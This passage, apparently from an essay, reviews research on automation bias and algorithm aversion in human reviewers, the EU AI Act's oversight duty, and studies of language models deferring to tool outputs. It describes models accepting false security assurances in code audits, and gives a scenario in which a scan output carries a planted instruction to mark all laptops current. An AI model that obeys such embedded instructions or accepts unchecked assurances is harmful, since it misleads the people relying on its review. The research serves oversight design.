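| Reversibility | Usually good: a technician can correct an entry or restore an earlier version, though not always deleted data or leaked secrets | Often poor: a court can quash a conviction but cannot give back the years in prison |
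| Speed of feedback | Hours or days for a ticket sent to the wrong team; perhaps never for a plausible wrong entry | Often years, and in some Horizon cases about two decades |
| Error frequency | Often high enough to estimate from a sample | Often unknown overall, and higher among disputed records than among all records |
| Independent check | Usually available, such as opening the laptop | Often expensive, or in the hands of one side |
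| Who bears the loss | Mainly the organisation that keeps the record | Mainly the person whom the record describes |
| Can that person contest it? | Usually, by contacting the help desk | In principle, but often only with evidence that somebody else holds |

When two sources disagree, the chance that each is right is calculated the same way in routine IT work and high-stakes review, because it depends only on how often each source is right and whether they make the same mistakes. The numbers are harder to get in high-stakes work. The technician can open 50 disputed laptops next week and count how often the scanner was right. The Post Office could have commissioned independent audits of a sample of disputed branches, but a single sub-postmaster could not.

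The decline in attention over a long series of prompts probably also occurs in some high-stakes work that involves long runs of correct records, such as reading hundreds of normal X-rays. The 5 per cent figure does not apply there, because it comes from paid testers with nothing to lose. The decline explains little about Horizon, where investigators dealt with one branch at a time and knew that the sub-postmaster disputed Horizon's figure. Their mistake looks more like strong automation bias, which fewer cases or more breaks would not have addressed.

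The defence that people check as much as is worthwhile applies least well to high-stakes review. It works for the technician when the company that benefits from the time he saves also bears the consequences of his errors. The Post Office saved the cost of investigating Horizon properly, while the sub-postmasters bore the consequences of Horizon's errors.

Ranking sources is also a poor way to decide whether someone is guilty. In the inventory, the scan was right in 68 per cent of disputes, so a technician with no time to check is wise to accept it. But by the same figure, there is about a one in three chance that the accused employee's form was right. Her manager should read the laptop's update log before deciding.

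## What brings reliance closer to accuracy

The manager can settle her dispute by reading one update log, but most reviewers have hundreds of records to check and no such log. The three views of how reviewers behave imply different remedies: warnings or training if they defer too much, an explanation of why the machine deserves trust if they override it too often, and easier checks if they are mostly saving effort. An organisation can also stop relying on the human check and protect itself in some other way.

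We can judge each remedy by whether reviewers reject more wrong records without rejecting more correct ones. The technician who caught 60 per cent of the scanner's mistakes still made the inventory worse, because he also replaced 70 correct entries. If a scanner is right 95 per cent of the time and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, rejecting an extra 1 per cent of the correct entries cancels the benefit of catching an extra 19 per cent of the wrong ones.

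### Warnings

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the right diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. For the first 60 images, participants also saw a diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI. It was right for 50 images and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mixture of colours. Participants then diagnosed another 25 images without the AI, so the researchers could see whether they would keep making its mistake.

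The first experiment had 175 students. Some read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 per cent were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments had 198 and 243 people, recruited online. Some read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased, and the others read only that such systems can help to reduce human error. The third experiment also had a group who read the warning but did not have the AI's help.

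| Experiment and group | Errors on the images the AI got wrong | Errors on the same kind of image with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

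The warnings did not make people noticeably more suspicious of good advice. In every group that had the AI, participants rejected its correct suggestions only about 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

Their effect on wrong suggestions is less certain. In the first experiment, students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than uninformed students, but only in the second half of the assisted images. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy, yet the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The general warning reduced errors considerably in the second experiment, but hardly at all in the third while the AI was on. Chance could explain the difference between these results, so the best guess is a modest effect between the two.

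In the third experiment, the warning may have helped people more once they were working alone. At that stage, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence that the warning protected people is weak.

Ignorance of the error rate does not seem to explain why students followed wrong suggestions. Uninformed students in the first experiment later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22 per cent of the time, fairly close to the true 17 per cent, but they followed more wrong suggestions than any other group. Students who had read "80% correct" gave the highest estimate, 35 per cent. Skitka's students likewise followed an aid they thought was wrong nearly one time in five.

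In the third experiment, turning the AI off would have been simpler than adding a warning and would have worked better. People without the AI diagnosed about 97 per cent of the 60 images correctly, compared with 83 per cent for the AI and about 94 per cent for people who had both the AI and the warning. A technician whose scanner is more accurate than any other source he has would do worse without it, and a warning is riskier for him. Suppose the warning reduced his acceptance of wrong entries by 16 percentage points, as in the first experiment, but raised his rejection of right ones by half a point. If the scanner is right 95 per cent of the time, that half point would cancel more than half of the benefit, and an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect it.

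Training can do more than a warning, but a little knowledge may not help. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024) in which 9,000 people identified aircraft with an AI's advice. Those who knew very little about AI tended to resist the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to relying on it appropriately. The researchers compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training them, so a course might not have the same effect. Still, the result is a reason to check that a short course does not replace resistance with over-reliance. In a smaller experiment on loan decisions, non-experts who received information about lending relied less on wrong predictions. Unlike general advice to be careful, knowledge of the subject gives a reviewer something to compare the machine's answer with.

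### Awareness as a legal duty

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system must enable the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The article calls this tendency automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

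The duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act places this duty on the provider, who controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, decides how many cases each overseer gets and how long she has for them. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles together could oblige deployers to address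 it too, although the text does not make this explicit.

They also fear that providers will treat the duty as just telling people that the bias exists. A recruiter with 40 seconds for each application would know about the risk after reading such a notice, but she still wouldn't have time to read the CV. The third tissue experiment gives another reason to doubt that notices are enough, since people who had just read a warning followed nearly a third of the AI's wrong suggestions, even though they could see the cells for themselves.

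It would also be hard to prove that a provider had failed in this duty. One wrong decision does not establish bias, so a court would need a series of decisions and some way of knowing which were right. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony about the conditions of review is more practical. An expert could testify, for instance, on whether time stamps show that cases were approved too quickly for anyone to have read them.

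The Act does not mention algorithm aversion. Providers might therefore design systems that encourage overseers to reject too much, which would leave the deployer to bear the consequences of the mistakes and could harm the people whom the decisions concern. Lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they prefer human errors to machines taking over decisions. That choice is coherent, but it neglects the half of our test that concerns accepting correct outputs.

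### Explanations

An explanation could help a reviewer reject a wrong record by exposing a bad reason behind it, or accept a correct one by providing a good reason to. It could also simply make the machine seem more competent.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI's answer up or down. The AI was 98 per cent accurate in ordinary tests, so the researchers altered some of the data it received to produce clear mistakes.

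People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer negative consultations, in which a person abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more negative consultations. The researchers found no comparable pattern for positive consultations, in which the AI corrects a person's mistake.

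Suppose the scanner lists a laptop as outdated, and its explanation shows that the listing is based on a reading from Tuesday. The explanation helps one technician reject the entry, because he remembers that the employee updated the laptop on Wednesday. It misleads another, who accepts the entry because he is impressed that the scanner keeps such detailed records.

The experiment supports this account only in part. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, so they can conclude that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. But they only measured trust and responsibility, using a questionnaire after the twelve tasks, so participants, like the Greek teachers, could have fitted their answers to what they had already done. Designers also can't tell from the opposing associations whether to add explanations, because that depends on which effect is larger in practice.

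Romeo and Conti also reach a mixed conclusion from their 35 studies, which had 19,774 participants in total. Explanations often made a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. In one study, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with coloured maps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The maps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. Another study offered several kinds of explanation for chemotherapy prescriptions, and none made people significantly better at spotting wrong recommendations. Explanations can overload people if they are very complex, or omit what people need to find the mistake if they are very simple.

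The review's main recommendation is to design explanations that get people to verify the answer themselves. This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations helped when they made a wrong answer much easier to check. But some of the review's evidence comes from a study of recruitment in which people who examined an AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Careful people may both examine recommendations more thoroughly and make better decisions anyway, so getting others to examine them more thoroughly might help less than this comparison suggests.

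### Deciding before seeing the answer

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested what they called cognitive forcing functions, which are meant to prevent this. Their 199 participants chose substitute ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it. Others saw it immediately, with an explanation or a statement of how certain the AI was.

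Romeo and Conti report that people in the forcing conditions followed fewer wrong suggestions than people with the simpler designs and performed similarly when the AI was right, so their reliance matched the AI's accuracy more closely. The main comparison combined the three forcing designs, so it is not clear how much of the benefit came from deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants also trusted and liked these designs less, so a company that chose its software based on reviewers' preferences would probably have rejected the version that helped. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most.

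Later experiments tested the order more directly. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to assess whether defendants were guilty, and those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) compared the two orders among 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI's answer first improved the doctors' diagnoses overall but also made them more likely to be swayed by its mistakes. Doctors who decided first tended to stick to their own answer when the AI's answer differed, and to become complacent when it matched. Deciding first can therefore protect people from wrong advice and still make them less accurate, because they also resist advice that would have corrected them.

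The clerk from earlier could use this method by typing an invoice's total before the software displays the figure it has read. A match is evidence that the total is right, because neither figure came from the other. If they differ, she looks at the invoice again. She would catch many of the software's mistakes this way, but she would have to enter every total by hand, which is the work the company bought the software to avoid. The company could ask her to do this only for large payments.

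The technician has less to gain from answering before he sees the scan. He has never seen the laptop, so his answer would be a guess, and committing to it might only make him resist the scan. He could read the employee's form first, but that would favour the form over the scan.

### Two answers, or part of the question

Another remedy is to show reviewers an alternative, because a single suggestion gives them nothing to compare it with. Xu and colleagues, who compared GPT-5-mini with panels of people, tested this on 122 questions about which the model was least confident. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 per cent without help to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's own 37.7 per cent.

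Most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Across the 122 questions, that is about eight more right answers in the first group and four in the second. The researchers concluded that people mainly adopted the model's right answers and did not learn to override its wrong ones. This is a fair summary of their results, though with so few questions they could easily have missed a small real benefit. They also noticed that people tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. A designer could test whether the order matters by shuffling the two answers.

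The researchers also tried giving people only part of each question. The model split each question into about nine smaller ones on average, people answered those for which the model's confidence was low, and the model combined the results. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents but lowered it by 42 points on difficult science questions. It made no difference when people judged whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive. In one such conversation, about gardening, the smaller questions covered the gardening advice but not whether the adviser was acting suspiciously. The 122 questions came from eight sources, so each of these figures is based on only a few questions. The gardening example still shows the danger that a reviewer can answer every question the software presents without considering the most important one.

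### Who should decide

If people add little to most of a machine's answers, software could send them only the cases where they are likely to help. Xu and colleagues tried this on a larger set of 952 questions, using the model's confidence and people's confidence to choose between their answers. The best rule was right on 69.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 68.9 per cent for the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish this difference from chance. A perfect rule, which would have chosen the human answer whenever only the people were right, would have reached about 78 per cent. The rules fell short because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at identifying its mistakes.

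This modest result is typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better than the person and gain it when the person was better. The losses were in decision tasks, while results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

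So a company should not assume that adding a reviewer will improve on a machine that is more accurate than she is. But the average covers many designs that nobody had tried to improve, and the experiments date from 2020 to 2023. Requiring the combination to beat both the person alone and the machine alone is also a demanding standard. A hospital that will not let an AI diagnose patients alone has to compare doctors who use it with doctors who do not, and the combinations did well on that comparison.

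Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, applied similar evidence to 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people cannot reliably tell which recommendations are wrong, though the policies assume they can, and that the usual remedies, such as explanations, have not changed this. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and then blame the official when something goes wrong.

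Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit this evidence to public review before using the system. Some companies have already moved away from human approval for certain tasks. For example, Anthropic replaced most permission prompts with a classifier.

### Testing the check

The usual reply to Green is that poor results in past experiments do not show that every form of review fails. An organisation can test its reviewers with planted errors, change the review design and test again. This reply partly concedes Green's point, because it requires the organisation to prove that its human oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight scheme for automation bias, but they expect European lawmakers and standards bodies to find this too expensive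 to require for every high-risk system.

A company that judges a new review screen only by how many planted errors its clerks catch could adopt one that makes its accounts worse. Suppose it randomly assigns clerks to an old or a new screen for checking invoices and plants 200 errors in each group's queue. Clerks catch 30 per cent of the errors with the old screen and 45 per cent with the new one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the software is right 95 per cent of the time, rejecting 0.8 percentage points more of the correct records with the new screen would cancel the benefit. If clerks normally reject about 2 per cent of correct records, the company would need several thousand verified correct records in each group to rule out such an increase, so most of the work in the test goes into these records.

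Planting errors also requires knowing the right answer. A company can put a wrong total on an invoice, but it is harder to plant an unfair hiring decision. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider promises that it will select every group at no less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. If it selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's. The overseer may still judge the selection fair after reading the applications, and European discrimination law depends heavily on context. If reasonable people disagree about whether the system made an error, nobody can grade the overseer on catching it.

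Green's argument is strongest when an organisation cannot show that its reviewers catch mistakes. The organisation may still want a person to decide, so that applicants can question someone and challenge the decision. But it should not count that person's approval as evidence that the machine was right. It will need other safeguards, such as limits on what the system may decide, an independent appeal, or a separate check by a language model if that proves more reliable.

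## When the reviewer is a language model

Language models now do some review work. A model that maintains an inventory may receive a scan from one program and a conflicting statement from an employee. Like the technician, it can accept one, reject one or check. Researchers have begun to study such choices with experiments first designed for people. They can observe only outputs, such as which source a model picks and how its answer changes when a record changes, so "preference" here means a pattern in those outputs rather than an opinion.

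### Ratings and bets

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) ran two experiments in mid-2024 on eight models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, and a small and a large version of both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta.

In one experiment, eight language models rated from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The researchers always gave the human a relevant profession and called the other option just "an algorithm", but the gap remained when they described the algorithm as an expert too.

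The other experiment resembled the bets that Dietvorst's team offered people. A model received ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and had to bet an imaginary $100 on either the expert or the algorithm for the next case. One forecaster was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and the algorithm was the better one in half of the trials. A model that always bet on the forecaster with more right answers would therefore have chosen the algorithm about half the time. When the predictions concerned students' results and criminal reoffending, the models bet on the algorithm about 70 per cent of the time. When they concerned heart disease, the models chose the algorithm in 53 per cent of trials and the cardiologist in 35 per cent, and made no choice in the rest.

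Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4. The table shows the probability that a model picks the better forecaster in a typical task, converted from their statistical estimates for the bets.

| Models | When the human is better | When the algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
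| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 usually bet on the algorithm even when the human had a much better record. Dietvorst's participants did the opposite, often betting on a human after seeing that the algorithm was more accurate. By 2026 most of the effect in models had disappeared, and the remainder was borderline significant (p = 0.06).

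The ratings changed too. The average gap between ratings of the human and the algorithm was close to zero for most of the newer models, and all six rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. The paper's best-known result, that models rate people as more trustworthy but bet on algorithms, therefore applies to models from 2024.

Even for those models, the two results do not strictly contradict each other. The rating question gave no information about performance, and a person can think well of cardiologists in general but still bet against a cardiologist with a poor record. The models' mistake was betting on the algorithm when the human had the better record. Perhaps the weaker models could not reliably count right answers in a list of ten, and the label influenced their choice when the count did not settle it. That would fit the improvement in 2026, when the models became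 better at counting. The models also showed no consistent preference when the researchers called both forecasters algorithms, so the words "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the difference.

### A small discount for human advice

A bet forces a model to choose one source, but a reviewer can also combine them. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) gave GPT-4 two numerical predictions per round and asked for a final figure. The prompt labelled each source as a human or a machine-learning model, or left it unlabelled. It also gave the true value from the previous round and how far off each source had been. Each combination of labels ran for 200 rounds in each order.

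The researchers measured the weight the model gave each source by how close its final figure came to that source's figure. If the scanner's figure is 60 outdated laptops, the employees' is 40 and the model answers 52, the model has moved 12 of the 20 laptops from the employees' figure towards the scanner's. The scanner's weight is therefore 12/20, or 60 per cent.

Compared with leaving a source undescribed, calling it human reduced its weight by 1.5 percentage points when both sources made large errors and by 1.2 when both made small ones. Calling it a machine-learning model made almost no difference. The gap between the two labels was therefore little more than one percentage point, which in the laptop example would move the final answer by about a quarter of a laptop. When one source was less accurate than the other and came second in the prompt, the human label reduced its weight by up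 to 2.5 points.

Feng and colleagues' estimates do not support their conclusion that GPT-4 penalised human errors more severely than algorithmic ones. When both sources made large errors, each extra unit of error in the previous round lowered a source's weight by 0.289 points if it was labelled human and by 0.301 if it was labelled an algorithm. GPT-4 gave slightly less weight to a source labelled human, whatever the size of the error.

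They also asked GPT-4 to rate its trust in each source. In the rounds with large errors, the human label had no significant effect on this rating, although it did reduce the weight GPT-4 gave the source. A model's stated trust is thus as unreliable a guide to its behaviour as a person's. Both experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and the second used only one, so neither shows how a current model would treat our technician's scan and form.

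### True and false notes about code

The sources in these experiments were forecasters whose predictions the model could not check. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied a review task in which the model had the means to check. They asked models to decide whether a C or C++ function, a self-contained piece of a program, had a security flaw. Each function came in two versions, one with a known flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. The study covers 916 such pairs, 11 model configurations from four companies and 16,572 audits, although most comparisons below rest on fewer than 100 functions per model.

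Along with the code, a model usually received notes from an analysis tool that the researchers had built. The notes listed what the code guaranteed at each risky step ("this value is checked before use") and what it did not. The researchers could replace true notes with two kinds of false ones:

- A *false assurance* went with a flawed function and claimed that the missing check was there. One such note cited line 12, which contained only an instruction to leave the function.
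- A *false alarm* went with a fixed function and claimed that the check the programmers had added was missing.

A model could refute either one by reading the function. To isolate the effect of falsehood, the researchers compared each false note with true notes about the same steps in the same function.

Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from about −3 to +7, in the two configurations that the researchers tested most fully. The table shows how false notes affected the first four configurations.

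| Model | Flaws found: true notes | Flaws found: false assurances | Fixed functions cleared: true notes | Fixed functions cleared: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances lowered deepseek-chat's accuracy by 11 points, while false alarms raised it. False assurances significantly reduced flaw detection in four of seven other models, by 13 to 19 points, with the largest drops in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

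The models' answers suggest why. When a note raised a false alarm, the model typically went to the line in question, found the check and called the note a false positive. When a note gave a false assurance, the model more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on. By a simple word-based test, which misses some cases, deepseek-chat disputed 80 per cent of false alarms but only 28 per cent of false assurances, and Kimi K3 disputed 61 and 24 per cent. The older qwen-plus, however, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

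The practical effect depends on how often a tool gives false assurances. If it does so for one flawed function in 20, a fall of 19 points means about one extra missed flaw in 100. That loss is small, but the measured benefit of true notes was also small, so adding a tool's notes may not improve the audit.

### Measuring the direction of deference

Changes in accuracy can fail to reveal deference. If a model calls 95 in 100 functions flawed whatever the notes contain, a false alarm can hardly raise that number. The model will seem unaffected by false alarms, though it may not have examined them. Several models in the study had a strong tendency to call functions flawed. For example, qwen-plus called 77 per cent of functions flawed when given true notes about the relevant steps.

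Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved a model's verdicts towards what the notes claimed:

assurance shift = P(safe, given false assurances) − P(safe, given true notes)

alarm shift = P(flawed, given false alarms) − P(flawed, given true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

They calculated the assurance shift on flawed functions and the alarm shift on fixed ones. Suppose a model calls 25 of 100 flawed functions safe when given true notes and 36 when given false assurances. Its assurance shift is +0.11. If it calls 33 of 100 fixed functions flawed when given true notes and 21 when given false alarms, its alarm shift is −0.12, which is negative because the false alarms made it less likely to call the functions flawed. The asymmetry is 0.23. These figures are close to deepseek-chat's results.

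A model that followed both kinds of false note equally would have an asymmetry of zero, even if its accuracy fell sharply. A positive asymmetry means that assurances moved the model more than the other kind of note did. The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down their prediction before testing seven new models. The average asymmetry across those seven was 0.16, with a plausible range from 0.10 to 0.24, and six of them had a positive asymmetry.

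The measure does not fully correct for a model that favours one verdict. With only two verdicts, each shift is essentially the change in accuracy with its sign reversed, so a model that calls everything flawed still has little room to shift. In the seven new models, both kinds of false note also shifted verdicts towards "safe" on average, by 0.11 for assurances and 0.06 for alarms. A general drift towards "safe" would also produce a positive asymmetry. The models disputed the alarms in their answers, which is better evidence that they check alarms and accept assurances.

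### Why instructions failed and a separate check helped

False assurances might simply be harder to refute, because showing that a check is missing requires reading the whole function, while a single line can show that one exists. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the notes in a separate request and asked it only to compare each claim with the code.

| Claim in the notes | Share that deepseek-chat judged false |
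|---|---|
| False assurance | 76% |
| True assurance | 2% |
| False alarm | 79% |
| True warning | 45% |

The model could refute most false assurances when it had to check them. Its ability to tell true claims from false ones (d′) was about 2.8 for assurances but only 0.9 for warnings, because it also rejected nearly half of the true warnings. It was therefore better at checking the kind of claim it seldom checked during an audit. However, false assurances were somewhat harder to refute than false alarms. The model refuted every false claim in 48 of 57 functions with false alarms, but in only 36 of 57 with false assurances.

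The researchers tried to make deepseek-chat check the assurances by rewording each one as a claim to verify. Its detection of flaws under false assurances rose from 64 to 82 per cent, but they had picked this wording as the best of four on the same 83 functions, so luck probably accounts for some of the rise. On new functions, detection rose from 38 to 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking the model to quote the code before relying on a note helped less than the rewording in the first trial. Printing the cited line beside the note had no effect, even though the line contradicted the note. Removing the assurances altogether lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

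Checking the claims in a separate request worked better. In the final version tested, the model first marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quotes the line that decides it. The audit then runs in a new request that lists the refuted claims as contradicted by the code. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised the share of flaws that deepseek-chat detected under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent, without reducing its accuracy with true notes. The model found 23 flaws it had previously missed and missed 6 it had previously found.

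This is probably because an instruction inside an audit competes with everything else there, and a model can produce a complete answer without following it. In a separate request, a verdict on each claim is the whole answer. Stating the result also seems to matter. In an earlier trial, listing refuted claims as contradicted raised detection by 13 points, while leaving them out raised it by 6.

For qwen-plus, the gain on the 300 pairs was 6 points, from 78 to 84 per cent, while its detection with true notes fell by 5 points. Chance could explain either change. This model had less room to improve, and the extra step did not make it dispute more notes. The study is too small to establish that the two models differ, and no other model had this test. The remedy also doubles the number of requests. All the audits concerned short functions in isolation, and the tool was the researchers' own, so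 commercial tools with less obvious mistakes might mislead models more.

### Similar behaviour, different causes

Liu and Gao compare their result with automation bias in people, who can let a machine's output replace the checking it was meant to support. A model that repeats "this value is checked" without reading the line behaves much like a clerk reassured by a green tick. But some of the best explanations of the clerk's behaviour do not apply to the model.

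Fatigue could not have built up in this study because each audit was a separate request. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, the model had not been through a long uneventful period before each one. The classifier that reviews agent commands also showed no sign of fatigue, catching dangerous commands at the same rate throughout a session.

Saved effort does not explain a model's behavior well either. A clerk who skips a check gains time for something else, and a large enough bonus can persuade her to do the check. A model has no other use for the time, and the people who run it decide how much text it may produce. The imaginary $100 in Bo's experiment was just text in the prompt. Training may still have produced habits that resemble saving effort. Liu and Gao suggest that models trained to agree with users may more readily accept statements that reduce the work to be done, or that a prompt about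 security may make alarms more prominent than reassurances. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

The causes matter because remedies depend on them. Rest breaks and bonuses have no obvious counterpart for a model, but a company can split a model's task into separate requests, a procedure it would struggle to impose on a clerk for every invoice. Models are also easier to test, because a researcher can give one the same record under both labels hundreds of times, in separate requests that share no memory. Each Greek teacher could mark an exercise under only one label, because she would have remembered it the second time. However, a bias in one model affects every company that uses it, not just one queue as a careless clerk would.

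### What developers tell their models

Developers publish guidance on how their models should treat tool results and statements from users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everything else that enters a conversation. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Tool results, search results and documents, including those a user shares, are "conversational inputs". Claude should take any instructions in them into account as information but need not obey them.

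Anthropic also wants Claude to judge how reliable such inputs are. For example, Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there’s clear evidence it is faulty", but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. This is a sensible starting point, but its weakness is that a model may not look for the evidence. In the code audits, the models often did not, even when the function they were reviewing clearly showed that a note was false.

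OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority to settle conflicts between them. The first version, from 2024, placed tools at the bottom. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, that version told models to assume by default that tool outputs and attached files contain untrusted data, and to treat instructions in them as information. A later update, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for August 2026, clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which bears more directly on a user who is mistaken about a fact.

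Ranking whose instructions a model should follow does not determine who is right about a fact. A user with the authority to direct the model may be wrong about her laptop when a scanner with no authority is right. "Untrusted" is best read as a warning against following instructions in a tool's output, not as a reason to reject every scan.

### The scan, the form or the conflict

Suppose a model maintains the laptop inventory, and the employee writes that she has updated the laptop the scan lists as outdated. Her statement is evidence about the laptop. If she adds "so change the entry to current", that is an instruction, and the model should follow it only if the company allows her to edit the inventory. If the scan's output includes a line telling the reader to mark every laptop on the floor as current, the model should not follow it but should tell the technician about it.

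The model should choose between the scan and the form as the technician would. It should keep the scan if the scan ran after the reported update and clearly reached the right laptop, and keep the form if the update came after the scan and seems to have finished. It should report the conflict if it cannot tell which case applies and cannot check, or if somebody might use the entry against the employee. In each case, it should store both values with their dates and sources so that somebody can reverse the decision later.

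Checking first is often the best choice for a model, because a check may cost very little. For a disputed laptop, a technician's £1 check was worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about £3.10. If a model can read the laptop's update log for a penny, the threshold falls to about 3 pence, so the model should check nearly every dispute.

The code audits also suggest checking some entries that nobody disputes. A model may examine an "outdated" entry because it is an alarm, but accept a "current" one because it is an assurance. If 20 of 1,000 laptops are outdated and a scanner is right 95 per cent of the time, it will list 932 as current, and one of those entries will be wrong. Checking all 932 in separate requests at a penny each would cost £9.32, which is worthwhile if leaving one outdated laptop on the network would cost more. The check has to read the version from the laptop itself,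 because a second query to the scanner could return the same stale entry.
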